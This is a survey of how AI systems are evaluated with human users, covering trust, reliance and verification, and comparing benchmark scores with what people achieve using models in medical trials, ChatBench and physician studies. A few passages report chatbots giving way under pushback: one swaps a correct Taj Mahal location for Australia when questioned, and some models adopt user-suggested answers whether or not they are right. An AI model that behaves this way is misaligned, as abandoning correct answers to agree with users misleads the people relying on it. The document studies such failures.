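# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of AI systems: measuring trust, bias and verification

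## Trust, reliance and verification: what is measured and why

Human-in-the-loop evaluation tests an AI system together with the people who use it. A study gives the model to people doing a task and records what they ask, what they believe, what they check and how the task turns out, whereas a benchmark counts the model's right answers to a set of questions. The methods come largely from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and many are decades older than chatbots.

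*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks a language model to name an accomplished Canadian singer. The model answers "Johnny Cash", who was American. If the user is writing a pub quiz, an evaluation could measure whether she copies the name straight onto her answer sheet, looks Cash up first, or rejects the name because she already knows he wasn't Canadian.

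Her trust is what she believes about the chatbot, her reliance is what she does with its answer, and looking Cash up is verification. The result includes whether the answer sheet is right, how many minutes she spent, and perhaps an argument in the pub. An evaluator can infer little about the other three from the result alone, since a correct sheet can come from a careful check or from luck, and a wrong one from a user who had doubts but ran out of time. Mistakes do more harm in other settings. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had made up.

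### The terms

Some authors define trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to act, and a few as the act itself. The definitions below separate attitude from behaviour. The examples continue with the quiz-writer, who now asks the chatbot twenty questions; the numbers are made up.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: how far a person expects the AI to be right or helpful | She expects 18 of the 20 answers to be right |
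| Reliance | Behaviour: acting on the AI's output, whatever the person says about trusting it | She copies an answer onto her sheet |
| Overreliance | Acting on AI output that is wrong, or handing over a decision that the person ought to make; "overtrust" is the matching attitude | She copies "Johnny Cash" |
| Underreliance | Rejecting AI output that is right and would have helped | The chatbot offers Joni Mitchell, a Canadian, and she leaves the question blank |
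| Appropriate reliance | Following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong | She keeps Mitchell and drops Cash |
| Trust calibration | The match between how accurate a person thinks the AI is and how accurate it is | She expects 18 right answers and gets 18 |
| Discrimination | The ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones | She picks out the two wrong answers |
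| Automation bias | The tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence | Her encyclopedia lists Cash as American, and she goes with the chatbot |
| Verification | Any act that tests an AI output against something other than the output itself | She looks up where Cash was born |
| Seeded error | A known mistake that experimenters place in the AI's output to see whether participants catch it | Researchers plant "Johnny Cash" on purpose |
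| Initial answer | The answer a participant commits to before seeing the AI's advice | She writes "Leonard Cohen", then opens the chatbot |
| AI-alone, human-alone and assisted accuracy | The share of tasks done correctly by the model without a user, by the person without the model, and by the two together | The chatbot gets 18 of 20, she gets 12, and together they get 17 |

Calibration (estimating how often a chatbot is right) is easy to confuse with discrimination (telling its right answers from its wrong ones). A quiz-writer who expects 18 of 20 answers to be right, and gets 18, is perfectly calibrated on average. But if she has time to check only two answers and picks them at random, her chance of checking any particular wrong answer is one in ten.

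Verifying a chatbot's output requires an outside source, and asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" does not provide one. In an example from Passi and colleagues, a chatbot gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, but when the user questions the answer, it responds with an apology and a new location, Australia.

The table defines appropriate reliance by outcome, as most studies do. Passi and colleagues contrast this with a definition based on strategy, which they take from Fok and Weld. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which happens to be wrong. This is overreliance if graded by outcome but appropriate if graded by strategy, because the AI was much more likely to be right. Passi and colleagues think the strategy definition suits generative AI better, and it seems fairer to the user. However,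 the evaluator must know how accurate both the person and the model are on that kind of question, whereas grading by outcome requires only an answer key. The unfairness of outcome grading matters less when a study counts many decisions and does not infer bad judgement from a single one.

### Why trust does not settle reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. They place it in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Reliance is a behaviour, so an operator can trust an automatic system without relying on it. The operator may intend to use the system but have no time to switch it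 on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves.

People can rely on a chatbot more or less than they trust it. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risk and exploration among the factors besides trust that affect reliance. With ten minutes to go before the quiz, the quiz-writer may copy an answer she half doubts. A pharmacist who thinks a chatbot is nearly always right may still look up a child's dose, because the rare error would be grave. Although neither is being inconsistent, a questionnaire would show that the pharmacist trusts the chatbot far more, while a log of their behaviour would show that the quiz-writer relies on it more.

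Reliance also depends on a person's opinion of their own ability. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats reliance as a choice between doing a task with automation and doing it manually. People can choose badly because they don't notice that they have a choice, or because they misjudge how useful either option is. Someone who knows nothing about music might sensibly rely on a chatbot that she rates at 70%, while a music critic might sensibly ignore it.

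A trust questionnaire may be a poor stand-in for behaviour. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, measured people's general tendency to trust automation with a "complacency" scale and then had them watch for automation failures. When the system's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures and low scorers 18.7%, the reverse of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See's tentative explanation is that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system in front of them. This is one condition of one experiment, and a general disposition to trust is different from trust in a particular system, but the result does not support the idea that more trusting people are less careful.

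Inferring trust from behaviour is no safer. If the quiz-writer would have written "Johnny Cash" without help, her agreement with the chatbot shows neither trust nor reliance. Many studies therefore collect an initial answer before showing participants the AI's answer.

### Where the ideas come from

Concern about people who supervise machines goes back to industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer had taken over routine control and a person stayed on to monitor it. The computer was installed because it did the job better than the operator, yet the operator had to make sure it did the job well. Bainbridge called this task impossible. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can and decides faster than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.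 And if it was installed because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge those decisions by.

People also get worse at monitoring an automated system over time. Skills fade without practice, so a once experienced operator may take over as a novice when the plant is behaving strangely. Attention fades sooner. Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour for a display on which little happens, and she expected poor monitoring of any system that had worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, people can tick a box labelled "I have reviewed this answer" without checking the answer, so a study that counts ticks as verification may overcount it.

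Checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She also warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Experimenters who seed errors in a study face the same difficulty, because too many errors change the trust they set out to observe.

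Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the most investment in training their operators. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar argument against the view that overreliance will fade as language models improve. They say better models make more convincing errors, which users will find harder to detect. They may well be right about detection, but that doesn't settle whether total harm goes up or down, because a user who misses every error still does well if errors are rare enough.

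In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures the names that much of the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms, which arise because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches it every time but also sounds in 1% of normal hours, operators will hear about ten false alarms for each true one and have good reason to stop listening. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever work remains. The term is useful because it lets evaluators assign part of the blame for bad reliance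 to people other than the user.

Lee and See give cases of misuse and disuse of automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

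Lee and See attributed both failures to a mismatch between trust and what the system can do, which they described in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely a person's level of trust matches the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. It is low if a system ranges from poor to excellent across tasks and a person's trust hardly changes. (Discrimination, in the table above, is much the same idea applied to single answers.) Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a person trusts a chatbot's grammar corrections and its legal citations to different degrees, according to how good it is at each. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, and drops,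 for instance, when the question concerns last week's news and the model has no access to the web. An average trust score can look perfect while resolution and specificity are both poor.

### Users and raters

The "human in the loop" in an evaluation can be a user or a rater. A user has a task, and the study measures how well the user and the model do it together. A rater only reads an output and scores it, and the study treats the score as a measurement of the model. The quiz-writer is a user. A rater would instead see the question and the answer "Johnny Cash" and score the answer for, say, accuracy and clarity.

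When users accept confident wrong answers, that is a finding about how people fare with the model, but when raters do, it is a measurement error that credits the model for its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues report that raters often prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that people do better work with a model. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that reward models, which stand in for human judgement during a language model's training, tend to favour certainty over accuracy. The raters' mistake can thus make the chatbot more confident when it answers users.

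A study can have participants complete a task and then ask them what they thought of the assistant's answers. Their opinions give some evidence about satisfaction or trust, but evidence about accuracy has to come from the task.

### What language models changed

Reliance research long used a simple framework from the study of human advice, called judge-advisor, in which one party recommends and the other decides. When studies of AI advice multiplied around 2020, the advisor was typically a model that produced a single label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", and the person accepted or rejected it. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why this framework fits chatbots poorly.

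The output is now open-ended text, which can be partly right. Suppose the chatbot adds a paragraph on Cash's career in which the song titles are correct and the nationality is wrong. The quiz-writer uses the titles and drops the rest. Whether she relied on the answer depends on whether reliance is measured by claim, by sentence or by whole reply, and the evaluator has to choose that unit in advance. People may also accept a chatbot's argument and reject its recommendation. Long answers take more work to check, and Passi and colleagues found that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead of checking. The same prompt may also produce a different answer next time, so one user's check may not apply to the answer another user gets.

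In a conversation, the user's question shapes the reply and the reply shapes the next question, so the model can influence the user as much by how it frames a problem as by what it recommends. The evidence on whether more conversation helps is mixed. Passi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Bowman and colleagues in which exchanges over several turns helped users judge a model's answers. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested open-weight models of 1 to 72 billion parameters by splitting questions into simpler steps and spreading them over a dialogue. The simpler steps improved performance in isolation, but combining them in a conversation made the models less reliable. When models first declined to answer and then switched to a suggested answer, they often did so at nearly the same rate whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so a user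 who offers a guess and gets agreement has learned very little. The two findings are compatible, because users may get better at judging answers while the answers themselves get worse. Finding the net effect requires studying both together.

A conversation leaves a record of how the user behaved, unlike a single click on "accept". *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) linked users' behaviour during chats to measurements of their overreliance and identified five patterns associated with it. These are correlations, which the researchers present as a first step towards detecting overreliance while it happens.

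People also ask chatbots questions with no reference answer, such as whether to change career. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance on such advice by the user's outcome. Users overrely if they rely on the model and don't get the outcome they wanted, and underrely if they miss that outcome without the model but would have achieved it by relying on the model. This makes reliance measurable, but it counts a person who follows good advice and has bad luck as overreliant. To measure underreliance, the evaluator also has to use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened with the model's help, since nobody can observe this for the same person.

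## How benchmark scores compare with results when people use the model

Exam scores are the usual evidence that a language model could give useful medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, with 1,298 participants in the UK, that tested whether members of the public do better with such a model than without one. The researchers also ran the models alone on the same cases, which makes it possible to see where correct answers are lost between the model and the user.

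### A medical trial with the public

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best of five courses of action for each scenario, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers combined the lists into an answer key. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to choose it. Naming any one condition from the key counted as correct.

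The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers), or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

When given the full scenario directly, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that model users had (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of model users succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 47% in the control group. The groups did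 not differ significantly on the course of action, and only 43% of all answers were right.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. So more than a quarter of the models' success was lost because no relevant condition came up, and about half of the rest was lost between the conversation and the user's final answer.

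The first loss came largely from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out part of what the model needed. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two GPT-4o users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. This was partly inconsistency in the model, as the researchers say, but only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

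The second loss occurred when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap between models and users in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and a model answering alone can list any number of conditions. The question about the course of action allowed only one answer, and the gap on that question was much smaller (for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant).

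Users did not necessarily notice that the model had failed to help. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they were worse at naming conditions and no better at deciding what to do.

To test whether an existing benchmark would have predicted users' results, the researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with users' scores on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

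The trial is limited as evidence about current models because it collected data from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. Its participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to read about an illness. A real patient can feel where it hurts and has more reason to keep asking, but may also be too frightened or unwell to read a long reply, so it's hard to tell in which direction this biases the results. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a search engine already finds good advice, and a model might add more in rarer cases.

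### Exam questions turned into conversations

The medical trial compared exam questions with different scenarios about the same conditions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a closer comparison by using identical questions to test the models alone and people using them. The 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants saw a question on screen and answered it after chatting with GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The page blocked copying and pasting, because someone with a real question in mind has no exam text to paste. Each correct answer earned ten cents. Some participants gave an initial answer before they opened the chat, and others went straight to the chatbot.

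Chang and colleagues also tested the models alone in two ways. In the letter-only test, which several public leaderboards use, the model must reply with just A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, the model receives the same question and options but can reply in any form, and a second model extracts the chosen option from the reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The assisted column covers participants who went straight to the chatbot. The human-alone figures differ between models because different people used each one.

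| Model and subject | Human alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
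| Llama-3.1-8b, high-school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

Benchmark scores can be higher or lower than the results people get when they use the model. Scores on the letter-only test were off by 21 percentage points on average, and were usually too low for maths because a model that can only answer with a letter can't write out its working. Scores on the free-text test were off by 10 points, and for GPT-4o they were too high in every subject except moral scenarios.

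Predictions for individual questions were worse. The correlation between free-text accuracy and assisted accuracy was about 0.45. If sampling noise were the only source of error, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding people's unassisted accuracy to the prediction raised it only to between 0.55 and 0.63, so even an evaluator who knows how people and the model each do alone can't reliably predict how they will do together.

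The gap between the two models also narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o led by 25 points in the free-text test, but its users led by only 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they answered on their own first. A buyer who looked only at the benchmark would overestimate how much the larger model helps users.

Users' results differ from benchmark scores mainly because users often don't type the benchmark question. Users entered the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues also looked at conversations where the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out a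 number. In the medical trial, users failed much more often to submit a right answer that the model had given them. One likely reason is that a maths problem has a single answer to copy, whereas the medical chats produced several candidate conditions for the user to choose from.

When people answered first and then consulted a model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-8b, users scored higher than the model alone on 44% of questions and lower on 39%. With GPT-4o, they scored higher on 15% and lower on 57%, partly because a stronger model makes fewer errors for users to catch.

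### How the test format changes the score

The letter-only results show that a score can change substantially before any user is involved. In medicine, the format can determine whether a model looks dangerous. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Their prompt told the model to choose a letter from A to D, to use only the information in the message, and to pick an option even if it would normally ask a question first.

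*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) partly replicated that test with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios. One version kept the exam-style instructions, while the other dropped them and used messages like those a patient might type. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

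The effect was clearest in a case of an asthma emergency. The researchers gave each model the case 25 times with instructions to answer by choosing a letter and 25 times with a free-text reply. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times when choosing a letter and 25 times in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro was never right when choosing a letter but was right all 25 times in free text. Both models recommended emergency care in free text but usually chose the letter for a less urgent option. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

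The paper's title overstates its results. Models still recommended the wrong level of care in about 30% of trials with patient-style messages, and format effects do not explain those errors. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the constraints step by step from the original study's exact prompts, some models improved and others got worse. No patients took part, and language models wrote the scenarios and the "patient" messages and graded the free-text replies. The replication gives good reason to doubt the 51.6% as an estimate of what happens to users, but it does not provide a better estimate.

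If a model answers with a multiple-choice letter when tested alone but in paragraphs when it talks to users, the difference between the two scores combines the effect of the answer format with the effect of the people. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by having the model reply in free text in both settings.

### When simulated users can stand in for people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, using GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge who consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the rates for real participants.

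The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Scenarios that were hard for them were not reliably hard for people. If the simulated scores had matched those of real users, a line fitted through the two sets would have had a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the course of action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where there was virtually no relationship.

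Training the simulator on real conversations makes it better at predicting users' accuracy. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on participants' messages and submitted answers for 237 of the questions, then tested it on the other 159. The correlation between simulated and real accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama-3.1-8b. Before fine-tuning, the simulator rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it predicted perfect scores far too often.

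Those gains of 22 and 26 points are relative to the untrained simulator, which did worse than using no simulator. The free-text test, which has no simulated user, reached correlations of 0.49 and 0.61 on the same questions. Fine-tuning improved on those by 14 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama-3.1-8b. The evaluation was also fairly easy, because the held-out questions came from the same exam and the same pool of participants, who used the same two models. Even so, a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between questions.

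On this evidence, simulated users are good enough for testing the model's behaviour, such as whether it asks about symptoms before giving advice, or whether an update has broken something that used to work. They can also help developers narrow down a long list of designs before a trial with people, if the simulator has been trained on data from people doing the same task and predicts their results better than the free-text test does. They can't replace people in measuring assisted accuracy for a safety claim, and they don't reliably show how much users differ from one another.

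### People who gained from the model but still trailed it

Other studies have found large benefits from giving people a model, although the medical trial did not. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. One group could use several leading models of 2025, and the other could use only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

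Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of eight benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks had an expert comparison, and on three of those, novices with models also beat experts who had the internet but no language model.

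On most of the benchmarks with data, however, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants were not using the systems as effectively as they could have, although 83.1% of those with access tried to verify what the models told them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This result calls for some caution because a few participants found that exam's questions posted in full online. The sample was also small, with ten people doing all the written tests.

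The difference from the medical trial makes sense given what each control group could do with a search engine. People with a headache can find the National Health Service's advice in a minute, while novices facing specialist problems made almost no progress, which left plenty of room for a model to help. Any claim that a model helps or harms its users therefore depends heavily on which control group is chosen.

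*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

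That 92% came from only three runs, with a prompt that a physician on the research team had refined. GPT-4 "alone" so benefited from a skilled user and a case summary that clinicians had prepared. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to write better prompts might help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists several explanations for the gap, which include weak prompting and doctors anchoring on their first impression and dismissing correct suggestions that contradict it. It notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

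In the preprint *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, a small UK replication, 22 physicians each answered structured questions on four cases, using a model for two of them. They scored 66.3% without the model and 73.7% with it, which was still 21.3 points below the model alone. They had put only 30% of the case questions directly to the model, which may help explain the gap. The improvement is compatible with the American trial, whose confidence interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Both studies found a large gap between the assisted doctors and the model.

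The gap also depends on the task and on how the software presents the model's advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher on open-ended questions about how to treat a patient than those without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers built a version of GPT-4 for collaborative diagnosis in response to the result of Goh and colleagues. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who used it were more accurate than those with conventional resources and nearly as accurate as the model alone.

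### What the pooled experiments show

Studies differ so much in task and participants that it helps to look at many together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. To compare studies that used different measures, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

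People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over people alone "augmentation" and use "synergy" only when the team outperforms both people alone and AI alone. A study that leaves out the AI-alone score can show augmentation but can't establish whether there is synergy.

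The result depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination outperformed the human by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team in the pool used the same design for several tasks, including two on which the AI alone was 73% accurate. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at the task overrule the AI at the wrong times. This explanation fits the pooled data but was not tested with them.

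Human-AI combinations showed a performance loss when people chose from a fixed set of options and a slight gain when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 results came from creative tasks. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular product will perform.

The comparison with the better of the two also sets a standard that users often can't reach. In the medical studies, the model working alone received a complete case description written by doctors. A patient at home has no such description, and getting one is much of the difficulty. The shortfall shows how much could be gained by improving the interaction, but it doesn't show that the patient would have done better by leaving the case to the model.

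### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

A model that asks better questions and explains its answers more clearly should perform closer to its benchmark scores when people use it. It is unclear whether this is true of the models of 2026 in practice, because the recent evidence is only indirect.

In the broadest update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The earlier shortfall was 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each step.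 *AutoAnalysis* covers only peer-reviewed work, which tends to test older models, and its overall averages combine new and old models.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in a small preprint, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they sent vague opening messages for four cases, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of the 12 first replies, 9 gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The patient in the vomiting case was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection, but none of the models began by asking about chronic illness or regular medication.

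A short instruction to ask first and advise afterwards reduced the 9 replies to none, so at least part of the problem is easy to fix. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. Hua and colleagues' results give some reason to think that the first problem in the medical trial, missing information, persists in newer models. Their study used scripted and simulated patients, which is a reasonable way to study how a model opens a conversation but can't show whether users are now better at picking out the right suggestion once they have it.

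Answering that would require repeating the trial with current models and real participants. The control group would be harder to run than in 2024, when few searches returned an AI-written summary. Zhang and colleagues had to send their control participants to a separate results tab to hide such summaries. A control group that searched the way people now do at home would also be using a language model.

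## Designing a study with human participants

Suppose a charity is deciding whether the volunteers on its advice line should use a chatbot to answer callers' questions about welfare benefits. To be testable, a claim about the chatbot should specify the users, the task, the alternative and the outcome. "Experienced volunteers give more correct answers to benefits questions with the chatbot than with the handbook they use now" can be tested, while "the chatbot helps" is too vague. The charity might instead want to know whether volunteers notice when the chatbot is wrong, or whether a warning label makes them more careful. These questions need different studies. To compare the chatbot with the handbook, the charity needs a group that uses the handbook. To find out whether volunteers notice mistakes, it needs to include enough wrong chatbot answers to measure how often they catch them.

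### Users, task and outcome

Participants should resemble the people who will use the system. Many researchers recruit through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants, where recruitment is quick and cheap. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists instead, because experts may have ingrained habits that make them respond to AI advice differently from online workers. The charity would learn little about its experienced volunteers from testing people who have never seen a benefits form.

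Participants should also do the real task, not just predict what the chatbot will answer or rate its explanations. The task should be hard enough that people need help, but not so hard that following the AI every time is clearly best. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked participants to predict from grades and family background whether a university student would graduate or drop out. They first tried the task on colleagues and acquaintances, who were right 70% of the time, and then set the AI's accuracy at 73%. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave participants logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to count the beans in photographs of a jar by eye. They avoided factual questions because people can't work out an answer they don't already know.

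Someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer before the study starts. Fogliato and colleagues used the majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists for each X-ray. They chose the X-rays on which those radiologists disagreed most, because advice can influence people more on difficult cases. This made the answer key less certain, and the accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary X-rays. For the charity, two benefits specialists could write answers independently and drop any question they can't agree on.

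A poorly chosen outcome measure can hide an effect. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each X-ray, most of which were absent. Their diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start, and on 89% when they saw it after making their own diagnosis. But the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who reported nothing would also have matched it on 89%. The difference was clearer among the flagged findings alone, where radiologists matched the AI on 71% when they saw its output from the start and 65% when they saw it afterwards.

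The person who receives the advice may also not be the person it is meant to help. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) gives the example of an alert that is shown to a doctor but meant to improve the patient's health. If the alert makes no difference to patients, the prediction may still be sound, and the problem may be how it reaches the doctor. The charity should therefore record both what the volunteer decided and what the caller was told.

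### Comparison arms

An arm is a group of participants who work under the same conditions. A full study of the charity's chatbot would have one arm with no tools, one with the handbook and one with the chatbot. The charity would also run the chatbot on the same questions without participants. The arm with no tools shows what volunteers already know. Comparing the chatbot arm with the handbook arm shows whether the chatbot improves on current practice, and comparing it with the chatbot's score alone shows whether volunteers improve on the chatbot's answers.

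Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn these scores into a scale. The bottom is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The top is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. If the top is barely above the bottom, the two answers contain much the same information, and redesigning the screen won't make the team much better than its stronger member.

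Bo and colleagues' results show why several scores are useful. On the logic questions, their participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing advice from GPT-4o. That looks like a success until one learns that the advice, by design, was right about half the time, so participants would have done better by always following it. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either the participant or the model had it would have scored 62.1%. (This is a stricter standard than Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker, who can still lose a good bet.)

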